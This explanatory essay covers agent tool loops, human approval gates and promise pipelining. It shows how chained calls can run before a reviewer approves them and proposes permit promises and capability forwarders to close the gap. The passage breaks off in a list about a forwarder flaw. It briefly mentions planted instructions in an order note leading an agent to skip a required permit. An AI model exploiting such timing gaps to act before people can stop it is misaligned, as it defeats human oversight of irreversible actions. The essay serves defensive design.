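# Pipelined agent actions and per-step human approval

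## What happens between one agent action and the next, and where can a person step in?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as querying a database, editing a file, moving money or sending a message. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness sends the model its input, runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results. Most agents work one step at a time, and many products let a person approve or refuse a step before it happens.

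Working one step at a time is slow because the agent waits for each result before acting again. Programmers of distributed systems have long reduced such waiting with promise pipelining, in which a program sends a call that depends on an earlier call's result before that result has come back, using a placeholder (a promise) for it. An agent that chained its actions this way would spend less time waiting, but it might also leave no moment between actions in which a person could stop it. How serious that is depends on what creates the pause between actions and what uses it.

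### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It then runs the model once, called a model turn. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

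Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, then stops. Application code reads the arguments, performs the operation and sends the output back. Each call therefore adds at least one round trip (the time for a message to reach another machine and for the reply to return), and the model has to run again before anything else can happen.

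A customer-support agent might be asked to find a customer, find that customer's latest order, refund it, and email the customer the refund's receipt number.

| Call | What it needs from earlier results | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Find customer | Nothing | Reads a record |
| Find latest order | Customer ID | Reads a record |
| Refund order | Order number and amount | Moves money |
| Send email | Customer's address, receipt number | Sends a message |

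Every call after the first is a dependent call, meaning its target or arguments come from the result of an earlier call. In the ordinary loop, the model cannot write a dependent call until it has read that result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, relies on the same pattern. In the shopping example in MCP's *Tools* (2026), one call creates a basket and returns its ID, and the model copies the ID into the next call, which adds an item. Independent calls don't have to wait for earlier results, so the model can request several in one turn.

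*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider notion of dependency, under which a step also depends on any earlier result that influenced the decision to take it. The refund therefore depends on everything in the order record. For example, a note saying that the shop has already refunded the order should stop the model from requesting another refund, even though none of the call's arguments come from that note.

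There is always a gap between the result of one call and the execution of the next call that depends on it. The harness receives the result and runs the model, the model writes the next call, and the harness holds the complete call before executing it. The gap exists because the model cannot execute calls itself or copy in a value it has not seen. It wasn't designed for safety, but it lets the harness pause and show a person what is about to happen. The best time to pause is at the end of the gap, when the tool and its arguments are final.

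A harness can also continue without pausing, since whoever operates the loop controls the pause. In AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, tools execute automatically by default when the model calls them, according to its *Tool Approvals* documentation. Some loops run outside the application's control. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where the model may search, read the results and search again before the application receives anything. That loop normally returns control only when the work is complete or it reaches an iteration limit, though it returns early if the model calls one of the application's own tools alongside a server tool. AI SDK's approval rules do not cover tools that the model's provider runs.

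### Gates, monitors and effects that nobody can take back

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person or an automatic reviewer allows it. A monitor reads an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or halt the agent, but the actions don't wait for it. The same check can do either job. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can run a check on the user's request before the agent starts or while it works. It recommends the blocking version when the cost or risk of starting is too high, and the parallel version when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

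People also move between the two roles. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's stretches of work among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and watching may be the better method for editing code. It works less well for instant actions such as sending an email, because a person who interrupts after the email has gone out can't get it back.

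An irreversible effect is one that no later action can undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classes emails, money transfers and physical actions as irreversible. It distinguishes them from reversible effects, such as file edits and database writes, which a second action can reverse, sometimes for a fee, as with a refundable hotel booking. It also distinguishes them from effects that software can hold back for a while, such as changes to local files.

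Refunds are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) list refunds with bookings and emails as actions that nobody can undo. But they concede that their system gives each tool a fixed label, while a refund can become irreversible later, when it settles. For example, a shop may be able to cancel a refund in the first hour but not the next day.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. From a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% came from agents with a human in the loop in some way. Both figures are uncertain because a model classified the calls and could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make many harmless edits. The irreversible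 share is higher in the refund job, where one call in four sends an email.

### Where a gate can stand

Most gates are caller-side, meaning they sit in the harness, between the agent's steps. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of running it, then returns a list of pending calls and the run's saved state. The application approves or rejects each call and resumes the run from that state. Because the application can store the state, the reviewer can respond minutes or days later.

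A caller-side gate can check a tool's arguments as well as its name. One example in the AI SDK documentation sends payments above 1,000 to a person, allows smaller payments by administrators and denies the rest. The toolkit can also cryptographically sign each approval request, so that the approval holds only for that tool, that call and those exact arguments. Without the signature, a tampered browser could add an approval that nobody gave, because in the usual chat set-up the user's browser sends back the whole conversation each time. But signing requires the arguments to exist already when the person approves.

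A tool-side gate intercepts each call at the tool, just before it runs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made this easier in July 2026. A tool can now respond to a call that it needs input and include its questions. The agent's software collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. No connection has to stay open in the meantime. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) presents this as a way to pause for human approval in the middle of a tool call. Supabase, a database provider, wants to use it to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or a query that would delete data.

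A tool-side gate applies regardless of how the call reached the tool. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose agents hand work to one another to put any check that must always apply next to the tool with the side effect, because some checks run only for the first or last agent in a chain. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), however, the tool's question still passes through the agent's software, so the gate depends on that software to put the question to a real person. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the agent's software show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, but it does not prescribe a particular way of asking.

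The last point where a person can step in is the commit, when an effect becomes real outside the agent's private workspace. For Chen and colleagues, a local change commits when the system promotes it to the real workspace, and an outside effect commits when it goes out to a service, a user or a network address. Most tools commit their effects as they run, and Mohammadi and colleagues observe that common agent frameworks treat a tool's return as the sign that its effect is final. A gate at the commit separates running from committing. In their example, a travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately, but the email call returns only a notice that the message is queued, and the system sends it when all the steps are ready to commit.

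A reviewer at the commit can see the whole chain of calls. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage: it reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the on-call channel. Each call looks reasonable alone, so a person who approves them one at a time could well miss that the secret is about to leak. According to Chen and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex and several other products show approval prompts at the tool call, where the reviewer rarely sees that history.

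### What existing products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems can stop and ask a person during a run. Sixteen let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent may access, and 14 let them write rules in advance. Of these three controls, only the run-time request pauses the agent.

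| Design choice | Designs in the survey |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | Mostly a single command or call; also a batch, a plan, a file change or a wider permission |
| How finely | Each command, each tool, each plan or a whole session; in some designs it varies with risk |
| What triggers the request | Every action, a step outside the sandbox (an isolated environment), a dangerous pattern, a high risk estimate, a user's rule, or low confidence on the agent's part |
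| What the person can answer | Yes or no, often with "always allow"; sometimes an edit or a comment |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison, or a plan |

A typical approval prompt is short, such as the one described in *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for another toolkit, Strands Agents. It is a line with the tool's name, its input and a choice of yes or no. The harness prints it only if the tool is not on a list of tools that need no approval and the user has not already chosen to trust it. If the developer has enabled the trust option, answering "trust" once approves every later call to that tool for the rest of the session, whatever its arguments. Labels on tools can also help decide which calls need approval. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) suggest that software might approve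 read-only tools automatically and ask for confirmation of destructive ones, provided that the label comes from a trusted source.

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays, such as comparisons and plans, accompany file edits and plan approvals, while the command-by-command prompts that dominate daily use often show one raw line. These frequent prompts also tire people out. The survey relies on public documentation, so it may miss internal safeguards. Its claim that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe needs qualifying, because Cursor, which makes a coding editor, describes an automatic classifier in production that itself returns a decision to allow or block the small share of actions that need its review.

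### The refund, one step at a time

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes data tools, which look things up, from action tools, which change records or send messages. The first two calls in the refund job use data tools and can run without approval. The refund itself is an action, and BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that the guide lists large refunds among the cases to pass to a human. Suppose the shop therefore puts a caller-side gate only on refunds.

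1. The model asks for the customer's record. The harness runs the call and returns a customer ID and an email address.
2. The model asks for that customer's latest order. The harness returns order 5172, for $60.
3. The model asks for a refund of $60 on order 5172. The harness holds the call and shows it to a member of staff, who checks the order and approves. The refund runs and returns a receipt number.
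4. The model asks for an email to the customer with that receipt number. The harness sends it.
5. The model reports that the job is complete.

That makes five model turns, four tool calls and one wait for a person. When the request reaches the member of staff, they can see the customer, the order and the amount. If they refuse, the harness returns the refusal to the model, and the shop keeps its money. The email doesn't need separate approval, because at that point the model hasn't written it and there is no receipt number to include. What happens to that pause if the agent sends all four calls at once?

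## How does promise pipelining send a call before the earlier result exists?

An agent that sends all four refund calls at once has to write the second call before it knows the customer ID. Promise pipelining lets the agent put a promise where the ID belongs, and the machine that produces the ID fills it in later. The agent sends the second call early, but that call still runs only after the first has produced its result.

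### Three calls in the E language

E is a language for writing programs that run across several machines. ERights' *Promise Pipelining*, a page on the language's website, explains the technique with three calls to one remote server. The program calls a on an object x, and b on an object y. It then calls c on the result of a, with the result of b as the argument.

```
t1 := x <- a()
t2 := y <- b()
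t3 := t1 <- c(t2)
```

The arrow sends a call without waiting for the reply, and the program immediately gets a promise for each line's result. In a conventional remote procedure call (RPC) system, where one program calls functions on another machine, the calling program must wait for the actual results of a and b before it can send c.

| How the program sends the calls | What the caller waits for | Round trips |
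|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The reply to a, then to b, then to c | 3 |
| a and b in parallel, then c | The replies to a and b, then to c | 2 |
| All three together, with promises | Only the final reply | 1 |

Miller, Tribble and Shapiro (2005), in *Concurrency Among Strangers*, describe what happens to the pipelined messages.

1. The caller sends a and b. Each message carries a resolver, which is the right to decide what the matching promise becomes.
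2. The caller sends c straight after them. The message is addressed to the promise t1 and has the promise t2 as its argument.
3. The server queues a and b, because x and y already exist. It holds c, because the object that should receive c does not exist yet.
4. When a finishes, its result takes the place of t1 and the server queues c. The server may well run c before the caller has heard anything about a.
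5. The results travel back to the caller.

If b is slow, c can reach its target with an argument that is still a promise, which the target's code must handle. If the result of a turns out to be on another machine, E forwards c to that machine, or back to the caller if the result is there. The program still works, but c travels further.

A program in E can also create a promise explicitly and keep the resolver. Calls sent to that promise wait until the program resolves it, for instance when an outside condition is met.

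### The messages in Cap'n Web

Cap'n Web is an RPC system for browsers and web servers. In an example from Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025), the client calls one function to get the user's name and passes the name to a second function, which returns a greeting. The client sends three messages and receives one.

| Direction | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| To the server | `["push", ["pipeline", 0, "getMyName", []]]` | Call getMyName on the server's main object, which is number 0. The result will be number 1. |
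| To the server | `["push", ["pipeline", 0, "hello", [["pipeline", 1]]]]` | Call hello with result 1 as its argument. The result will be number 2. |
| To the server | `["pull", 2]` | Send back result 2 when it is ready. |
| To the client | `["resolve", 2, "Hello, Alice!"]` | Here is result 2. |

The second message can refer to result 1 because the client knows the number in advance by counting its own pushes. Each push takes the next number, starting from 1, and numbers never repeat on the same connection.

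The client receives the greeting but not the name as a separate result, because it never sent a pull for result 1. It can read the name in the greeting, but the results of most second calls don't include their input. Cap'n Web sends a pull only if the program waits for that result, and the call runs either way.

Suppose the shop in the refund example put all four tools on one Cap'n Web server. The client could push all four calls, using result 1 for the customer, result 2 for the order and result 3 for the refund, and then pull only result 4, the outcome of the email. The server would find order 5172, read the $60 from it and refund the money without the order number or the amount first passing through the harness.

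Cloudflare describes method calls on a promise as "speculative" because the client makes them before it has the object they act on. The server waits for the real result before running them, rather than guessing the result and starting work on the guess.

ERights describes pipelined calls as a lightweight case of mobile code, which is code that one machine sends to another to run there. The three messages in the E example form a single expression, which the server evaluates as an interpreter would. The expression language is tiny, with calls and references to earlier results but no built-in "if". Programmatic tool calling extends this idea by having a model write a short program that makes several tool calls.

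Cap'n Web also supports a limited form of repetition. Its map operation can, for example, fetch a photo for every friend on a user's list. The client runs the programmer's function once with a placeholder for a friend and records the function's calls. It sends the recording to the server, which replays it for each friend. The client can therefore request the calls without knowing how many there will be.

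### How many round trips it saves

kentonv (2013), in *Promise Pipelining and Dependent Calls*, compared three RPC systems on a piece of arithmetic: ((5 × 2) + ((7 − 3) × 10)) / (6 − 4). The username belongs to Kenton Varda, who created one of the three systems, Cap'n Proto, and later Cap'n Web. The server could only add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers at a time, so the sum took six calls. Three of them could start immediately, and the rest had to wait for earlier results.

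| Step | Calls | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2, 7 − 3 and 6 − 4 | 10, 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 × 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 + 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 / 2 | 25 |

Cap'n Proto sent all six calls together and needed one round trip, while Apache Thrift and ZeroC Ice needed four. All three systems had promises of some kind, and their clients ran independent calls in parallel. Promises alone let a program do other things while it waits for a result, but in Thrift and Ice the program needed the actual value before it could make a call that used that value.

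Without pipelining, the number of round trips equals the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. The refund job is a chain of four calls, so pipelining would again reduce four round trips to one. The server still has to do the same work in the same order.

The system's own developer created the calculator demonstration and chose a task that suits the system. As kentonv concedes, the obvious fix is a single function that accepts the whole expression, which would also take one round trip. The argument for pipelining is that programmers can keep small, general functions and combine them as needed. Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol* makes the same point with a file accessed over a satellite link. Opening a folder, opening a file in it, checking the file's size and reading it takes four round trips if the program waits for each result. A combined function would avoid that, but the designers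 would need a new one for every useful combination.

Bogle and Liskov (1994), in *Reducing Cross Domain Call Overhead Using Batched Futures*, offer better evidence because they measured running times, including on a task that suited their method badly. Their system, batched futures, collected a program's calls to a database and sent them together, and later calls in a batch could use the results of earlier ones. They modelled the average time per call as

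t = t<sub>c</sub> + t<sub>d</sub> / B

where t<sub>c</sub> is the time to run the call itself, t<sub>d</sub> is the time to cross to the database and back, and B is the average number of calls per crossing. Larger batches spread the cost of crossing over more calls, but the average can never fall below t<sub>c</sub>.

A program that only had to walk down a long list could batch every call. It ran up to about ten times faster over a network, and about three times faster with the database's main process on the same machine. Batching helped less on a standard benchmark that visits every part in a database and swaps two of each part's coordinates. Almost every second call returned a plain value, such as a number, and the program had to send the batch to get it. The average number of calls per batch, B, was only 2.33, and the program ran 1.7 times faster. This is close to the model's prediction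 of 1.6, since a crossing took about twice as long as a call and batching should therefore cut the average time per call from 3t<sub>c</sub> to about 1.9t<sub>c</sub>.

### When the caller has to wait

According to Cap'n Proto's documentation, a program can use a promised result only in further requests to the same server. For anything else, such as printing the result, comparing it with another number or using it to decide what to do next, the program must wait for the result to arrive. E forwards a call to wherever the result is, so it isn't limited to one server, but an E program must also wait before it can inspect a value.

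Miller and colleagues describe a toy application that resells goods. Before buying from the supplier, the program checks that the part is in stock, the buyer's credit is good and the shipper can deliver. It sends all three checks at once. The purchase sits inside a "when" block, which runs only after the answers come back, and the program buys only if all of them are yes. The purchase is not pipelined with the checks because the program needs their answers to decide whether to buy.

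In some cases, the program can also have the server make the decision. A participant in *Promise Pipelining: Is it a Good Thing?*, a discussion on the forum of the Spritely Institute, which develops a pipelining system called Goblins, gave an example. The original code divides a number by 3 if it is above 42, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from another number. The pipelined version calculates both answers, asks the server whether the number is above 42, and then calls a function that picks one of the two. This requires a server that offers comparison and choice as callable functions, and calls that do no harm if their results go unused. The program can safely do both calculations and discard one, but it can't both refund an order and refuse the refund, then pick one afterwards.

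Quinton Zondervan's 1995 MIT thesis, which ERights lists as related work, extended batched futures to simple "if" statements and loops to move more of the decision to the server. This saves more round trips, but the programmer has to write the decision rule before seeing the values.

### What happens when a call fails

In an ordinary program, an error interrupts the code that made the call. In a pipelined program, that code has already continued past the call, so E stores the error in the promise, and the promise breaks. A call to a broken promise doesn't run but produces another broken promise with the same error, so the error spreads down the chain. Miller and colleagues call this "broken promise contagion". If `a` fails in the E example, `c` never runs and `t3` breaks with `a`'s error, but `b` still runs because it doesn't depend on `a`.

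Systems differ on what happens when a call's argument is the result of a failed call. In E, the object that receives the call has to handle the broken argument. Bogle and Liskov's database refuses to run any such call. Under that rule, a failed order lookup would stop both the refund and the email.

Programmers can use contagion as a safeguard. In another Cap'n Web example, a client sends its secret key to a function called authenticate and, without waiting for the result, makes a second call on the session object that the function should return. The client can't forge a session object, so if the key is wrong, the second call fails too.

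Only an error triggers contagion, though. A note in the order record about an earlier refund is not an error, so no promise breaks and the shop pays again unless the refund tool checks for duplicates. Contagion also doesn't undo earlier calls, so if the email fails, the refund still stands.

When a connection drops in E, every reference across it breaks, and the sender can't tell which of its last messages arrived. A broken promise for a refund might mean that the refund failed, or that it went through and the reply got lost. In their 1988 paper *Promises*, Liskov and Shrira point out that even atomic transactions, which either complete entirely or have no effect, can't remove this uncertainty for actions in the outside world. Their example is a cash machine that fails while handing out money. A designer can at best make the uncertain period very short. An ordinary call has the same weakness,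 but a pipelined program may have several calls in doubt at once.

A promise can also wait forever if its value depends on itself. Miller and colleagues call this datalock. They knew of only two cases in many years of work by perhaps 60 programmers, although they admit others may have gone unnoticed.

### What order the calls arrive in

When an E program sends several messages through one reference (its link to a particular object), they arrive in the order it sent them. If one gets lost, none of the later ones arrive. The program can therefore send a message that relies on an earlier one without waiting for confirmation that the earlier one arrived.

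This guarantee doesn't keep out messages from other programs. Miller and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet that displays a bank balance. It requests the current balance and then subscribes to future changes. Another program's update could arrive between the two requests, and the spreadsheet would miss it. They solve this by having the account send the current balance to every new subscriber.

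Liskov and Shrira's design orders calls more strictly. A program sends its calls along a call-stream, which delivers them and returns their replies in order. In Argus, the programming language they worked with, each call also waits for earlier calls on its stream to finish. Calls on different streams can run at the same time. If two people use the same mail server, one person's request to read mail waits for their own earlier outgoing message, but not for the other person's.

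In E, an object can receive messages in order but finish the work out of order, because it can answer a message with a new promise and complete the work later. If one action must follow the success of another, the safest method is to make the second use the first one's result. The refund job does this, since the email needs the receipt number. If the email said only that a refund was on its way, it would need only the customer's address and could go out even if the refund had failed.

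### From call-streams to Cap'n Web

Miller and colleagues credit Liskov and Shrira with inventing promise pipelining in 1988, which is generous because their design did not allow a promise as an argument to another call. A program could send a series of calls without waiting, but it had to receive a result before passing it to another call. Liskov and Shrira considered sending the connecting code along with the calls, but judged this impractical where the machines at each end might use different programming languages.

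Batched futures removed the restriction. Phillip Bogle developed them in a 1994 MIT thesis, *A Safe, Efficient Object Database Interface Using Batched Futures*, and in the paper with Liskov. By then the programmers of Udanax Gold, a hypertext system, had independently built something similar. Miller and colleagues date that work to around 1989, while ERights gives 1991 or 1992. The code stayed private until 1999, and according to ERights no published document ever explained it.

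The Udanax work influenced the language Joule and then E, which Electric Communities released as open source in 1998. In the early systems, a client made calls and a server answered them, whereas in E either side can call the other. Cap'n Proto's protocol is based closely on E's, and Goblins also takes its design from E. The Spritely Institute's *Promise pipelining* explains the technique with a program that orders a car from a factory and sends the instruction to drive the car before the factory has built it.

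Cloudflare released Cap'n Web in September 2025. The company described it as new and still highly experimental, but was already using it in one of its own developer tools. In the talk *No REST for Cap'n Web*, Varda recommends it over the usual style of web interface for AI agents as well as people.

### Is it worth the trouble?

The Spritely forum discussion began when a programmer who posts as crock asked whether pipelining brings a real benefit or encourages chatty protocols, in which machines exchange far too many messages. crock also asked whether there is any evidence that anyone needs it. Another programmer, danfinlay, suggested that a caller could instead send a function for the remote machine to run, which would do everything that pipelining does and could also make decisions along the way.

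Defenders of pipelining largely accepted that sending code is more powerful, but they objected that both machines need a common language and the receiver needs a way to limit how much computing the code uses. Pipelining needs no shared programming language, and one defender called it reasonably safe without such limits. That may understate the risk, since others in the discussion noted that a very long chain of pipelined calls could also exhaust a server.

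Pipelining also seems easy to add. If a protocol already numbers its requests, its designers mainly have to let a later call use those numbers in place of its target or arguments. In *Promise Pipelining*, a later page of the same discussion, one Cap'n Proto user reports relying on it heavily because many convenient designs would otherwise need too many round trips.

Nobody in the discussion offered measurements. The closest thing was a second-hand recollection that Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system, had gained a lot of throughput from pipelining. The 1994 results are more informative and suggest that the benefit depends on the program. Pipelining helps a lot when calls form long chains and the program doesn't need to look at the results in between, but in the ordinary agent loop the model does look at them.

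## When does a pipelined call run ahead of approval?

An agent that doesn't need to read the results in between can send the whole refund job at once. In E's notation, with all four tools on the shop's server, the job looks like this:

```
customer := shop <- findCustomer("Dana Reyes")
order    := shop <- latestOrder(customer)
receipt  := shop <- refund(order)
sent     := shop <- email(customer, receipt)
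```

The shop still wants a member of staff to approve the refund, but whether the refund waits for that approval depends on where the approval gate is placed. Nobody seems to have tested human approval on pipelined agent calls, so the answer here is inferred from the well-documented rules for how these systems deliver calls.

### A harness that pauses when a result arrives

Suppose the shop's harness pauses whenever an order record comes back, shows it to a staff member and continues only if they approve. This works in the ordinary loop because the model can't request the refund until it has read the order.

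In the pipelined job, the harness retrieves only the result of the email, so the order record is never returned. The refund has already gone through by the time that result arrives, and nothing triggers the pause.

Pulling every result doesn't help because the results arrive too late. Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds to cross the network and each tool takes 10 milliseconds to run.

| Time | What happens |
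|---|---|
| 0 ms | The harness sends all four calls |
| 50 ms | The server starts the customer lookup |
| 60 ms | The server starts the order lookup |
| 70 ms | The server sends back the order record and starts the refund |
| 80 ms | The refund is complete, and the server starts the email |
| 90 ms | The email has gone out |
| 120 ms | The order record reaches the harness, which pauses |

The harness pauses 40 milliseconds after the refund goes through. More generally, if a message takes time d to cross the network, the order record arrives d after the refund starts, and an instruction to stop it arrives 2d after it starts. Even a reviewer who decided instantly could stop the refund only if it took longer than 2d to run.

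### A harness that checks each call before sending it

Many caller-side gates check the outgoing call instead of waiting for a result. A gate like this still works with pipelining, in the sense that it holds the refund. In Cap'n Web, though, the message it holds would look like this:

```
["push", ["pipeline", 0, "refund", [["pipeline", 2]]]]
```

The member of staff can see from this that the agent is trying to refund whatever the second call returns, but not that it is order 5172 or that the amount is $60. A harness could translate the message into "refund this customer's latest order", but it can't fill in a value that doesn't exist yet. Rules about amounts have the same problem. If refunds above $1,000 need a manager's approval, the harness can't check whether this refund is above the limit, so the safe choice is to assume that it is.

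The obvious fix is to wait for the order before asking for approval. The harness sends the two lookups together, retrieves the order and shows it to the staff member. If they approve, it sends the refund and the email together. This way, the staff member approves a real order, but the job takes two round trips instead of one, plus the time they need to decide.

The harness also needs a rule for handling the email while it holds the refund. A gate that works on raw Cap'n Web messages can't just skip the refund and let the email through, because Cap'n Web numbers results by counting messages. Without the refund, the email would become number 3, and its reference to result 3 would point to itself. The gate has to hold everything behind the refund or renumber the messages. A gate that works on the agent's list of calls, before they become messages, can hold some calls and let others through.

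### A gate at the tool

A tool-side gate receives the refund call on the shop's server, after the lookups have run.

1. The server finds the customer and then order 5172.
2. The refund call reaches the gate. The gate immediately returns a promise for the receipt and keeps the right to resolve it.
3. Once the gate has the real order, it shows the member of staff the order number and the $60.
4. If they approve, the gate passes the call to the refund tool and resolves the promise with the receipt number.
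5. If they refuse, the gate breaks the promise, and the email can't go out because it has no receipt number to include.

E's explicit promises are enough to build this. The mechanism works the same way for any condition, including human approval, which Miller and colleagues don't discuss. E can deliver a call before its arguments are ready, so the email tool may already have its call while the staff member is deciding. The tool's code must therefore wait for the receipt number before writing anything.

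Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a working system for programmatic tool calling that gates chained calls in a similar way. The runtime, the software that runs the model's program, intercepts each call just before the tool executes it. By then the program has received the earlier results, so the call has its real arguments. If the call needs approval, the runtime records it as pending and stops the program without giving it a provisional result. After approval, the runtime starts the same program again, supplies the recorded results of earlier calls, and executes the approved one. A rejection ends the run but does not undo earlier actions.

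Code Mode shows that a system can remove the model turns between tool calls and still keep the approval step, although it doesn't use promise pipelining to chain the calls. In a pipelined chain, a call that needs the refund's receipt number can't run until the refund has run, and the refund can't run until somebody approves it. The same is true of any later call that depends on the refund's result, whether directly or through any number of other calls.

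### The email that doesn't need to wait

Now suppose the agent writes the last line differently:

```
sent := shop <- email(customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

This email needs only the customer's address, so the server can send it as soon as the first lookup is complete, while the staff member is still reviewing the refund. If the staff member then refuses the refund, the customer will already have an email promising it.

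The gate worked as the shop intended, since no money moved without approval. But the shop had left emails ungated because, in the ordinary loop, the model didn't write the email until the refund had gone through. The refund gate therefore also kept the email from being sent before approval, though nobody had planned that. Pipelining removes this protection from every call that doesn't use the refund's result.

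A diagram of the job, with an arrow from each call to every call that uses its result, can show which calls are unprotected. A gate on the refund holds the refund and every call that can be reached from it along the arrows. All other calls can run before anyone approves. The original job has an arrow from the refund to the email, which the new wording removes.

Delivering the calls in order doesn't close the gap in E, because the gate can receive the refund first, return a promise, and then let the email through. Argus would hold the email if both calls used the same stream. Code Mode also holds it in most cases, because a pending approval stops the whole program, but the email still goes out if the model placed it before the refund in the program.

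The gap can also appear without pipelining. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, documents a toolkit that lets a model request several calls in one turn. The toolkit immediately runs those that need no approval and holds the rest. If a model requested the refund and the "on its way" email together, and only the refund needed approval, the email would go out before the refund was approved. OpenRouter doesn't discuss this case, but the outcome follows from the steps it lists.

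A pipelined call can run ahead of approval because pipelining orders calls by the data they need, not by whether they have permission. In the resale program, for example, the purchase call uses none of the results of the stock, credit and delivery checks, so only the "when" block stops the program from buying the part before the credit check returns. Miller and colleagues call this kind of waiting control flow, as opposed to data flow, where a call waits for a value it will use. A reviewer's decision belongs to control flow because it should determine whether the email is sent but supplies none of the email's text.

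### Turning the approval into a promise

The shop can close the gap by making permission a piece of data that the later calls need:

```
permit   := reviewer <- approve(order)
receipt  := permit <- refund()
sent     := permit <- email(customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

The agent can still send everything at once. The first line requests a staff member's approval for the refund and returns a promise for a permit. The refund and the email are both calls on that permit, so neither can run until the staff member approves. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the approval to each action.

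This repair is untested, but it closely resembles the Cap'n Web pattern in which a client must get a session object before doing anything that requires a login. The main difference is that a person decides, instead of a program checking a key. Whether the repair works depends on several details.

A refusal has to break the promise to stop later calls. If the approval call returned "no", that would be a normal result, and the later calls would still run. Miller and colleagues' function asyncAnd combines several yes-or-no answers into one promise, which becomes true when every answer is yes and false as soon as one is no. Their program then tests the value with an "if" before it buys anything. A shop that wanted both a manager and its fraud team to approve a refund could use a similar function, but the first refusal would have to break the promise, because pipelined calls have no "if" to test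 its value.

The refund and the email also need to be calls on the permit. If they only carried the permit as an argument, E could deliver them before the approver answered, and a tool that didn't check the permit would run even if the answer was no.

The agent must not be able to leave out the permit. In an ordinary distributed program, a programmer decides which calls depend on which, and can be expected to include the approval. Here the model writes the chain of calls, and it could omit the permit by mistake or because somebody planted instructions in an order note. If the refund and email functions exist only as methods of the permit, the agent can't call them without one. Cloudflare makes the same argument for session objects, where a programmer can't forget to log in first because without the session there is no object to call.

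The permit should also cover only what the person saw. *The Heart of Spritely*, Lemmer-Webber and Farmer's paper about the Goblins system, has an example of this problem. In an early draft, a student called Matilda writes an article for a community newspaper and her teacher reviews it. Matilda can change the title and the body but not the author's name. The teacher can only call a function named approve, which publishes the article. Any later edit or second approval fails.

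This neatly separates the power to write from the power to publish, but the code has a flaw. Matilda can keep editing until her teacher approves, and the approve function publishes whatever the article contains at that moment. She could show her teacher a harmless version and replace it before the teacher approves. One fix is to have the teacher send back a copy of the text she read, and to make publication fail if the current text differs. Likewise, a refund permit should name order 5172 and $60, work only once, and fail if the order has changed since the staff member looked at it.

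The protocol can enforce a dependency the shop has chosen, but it can't work out which calls need the permit, so someone has to decide. An email that says "We have received your request" should go out immediately, while one that says "Your refund is on its way" should wait. Both use the same tool and differ only in meaning. The shop could require a permit for every email in a job that includes a refund, which is safe but delays harmless messages.

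### Making sure calls go through the gate

A tool-side gate is useful only if the agent can't reach the tool some other way. Programmers have studied this problem as object-capability security. In Cap'n Proto, as in E, a reference to an object, called a capability, both identifies the object and gives permission to call it.

Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011), list the ways a program can get a capability. The program can start with it, create the object it refers to, receive it from its own creator, or get it in a message from a program that already has it. An agent that starts without a reference to the refund tool and never receives one therefore can't call the tool, whatever text the model produces. The shop can instead give the agent a reference to a forwarder, an object that filters calls before they reach the tool.

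A forwarder can filter calls, for example by passing on requests to read an order and rejecting requests to change it. An approval gate is a forwarder that holds certain calls until a person decides. A caretaker is a forwarder with an off switch. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace it to Redell's 1974 work and write it in about a dozen lines of E. The program makes two objects, one that passes every message to the target and another that cuts the connection. If the shop gave the agent the first object and a member of staff the second, that person could block all further refunds, including any that the agent had already sent but the server had not yet run. Unlike an approval gate, though, a caretaker lets refunds through until somebody cuts the connection.

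#### Checks that go out of date

Stefan and Mitchell found a flaw in one common form of this switch. They used a program called Murϕ, which explores every state that a small model of a system can reach and looks for violations of a rule. The rule here was that a forwarder must not pass on calls after somebody has switched it off. It held when only one message could be in transit at a time. With several messages in transit, as on a network, Murϕ found a violation. In the refund job, it would go like this:

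1. The agent's refund call reaches the forwarder.
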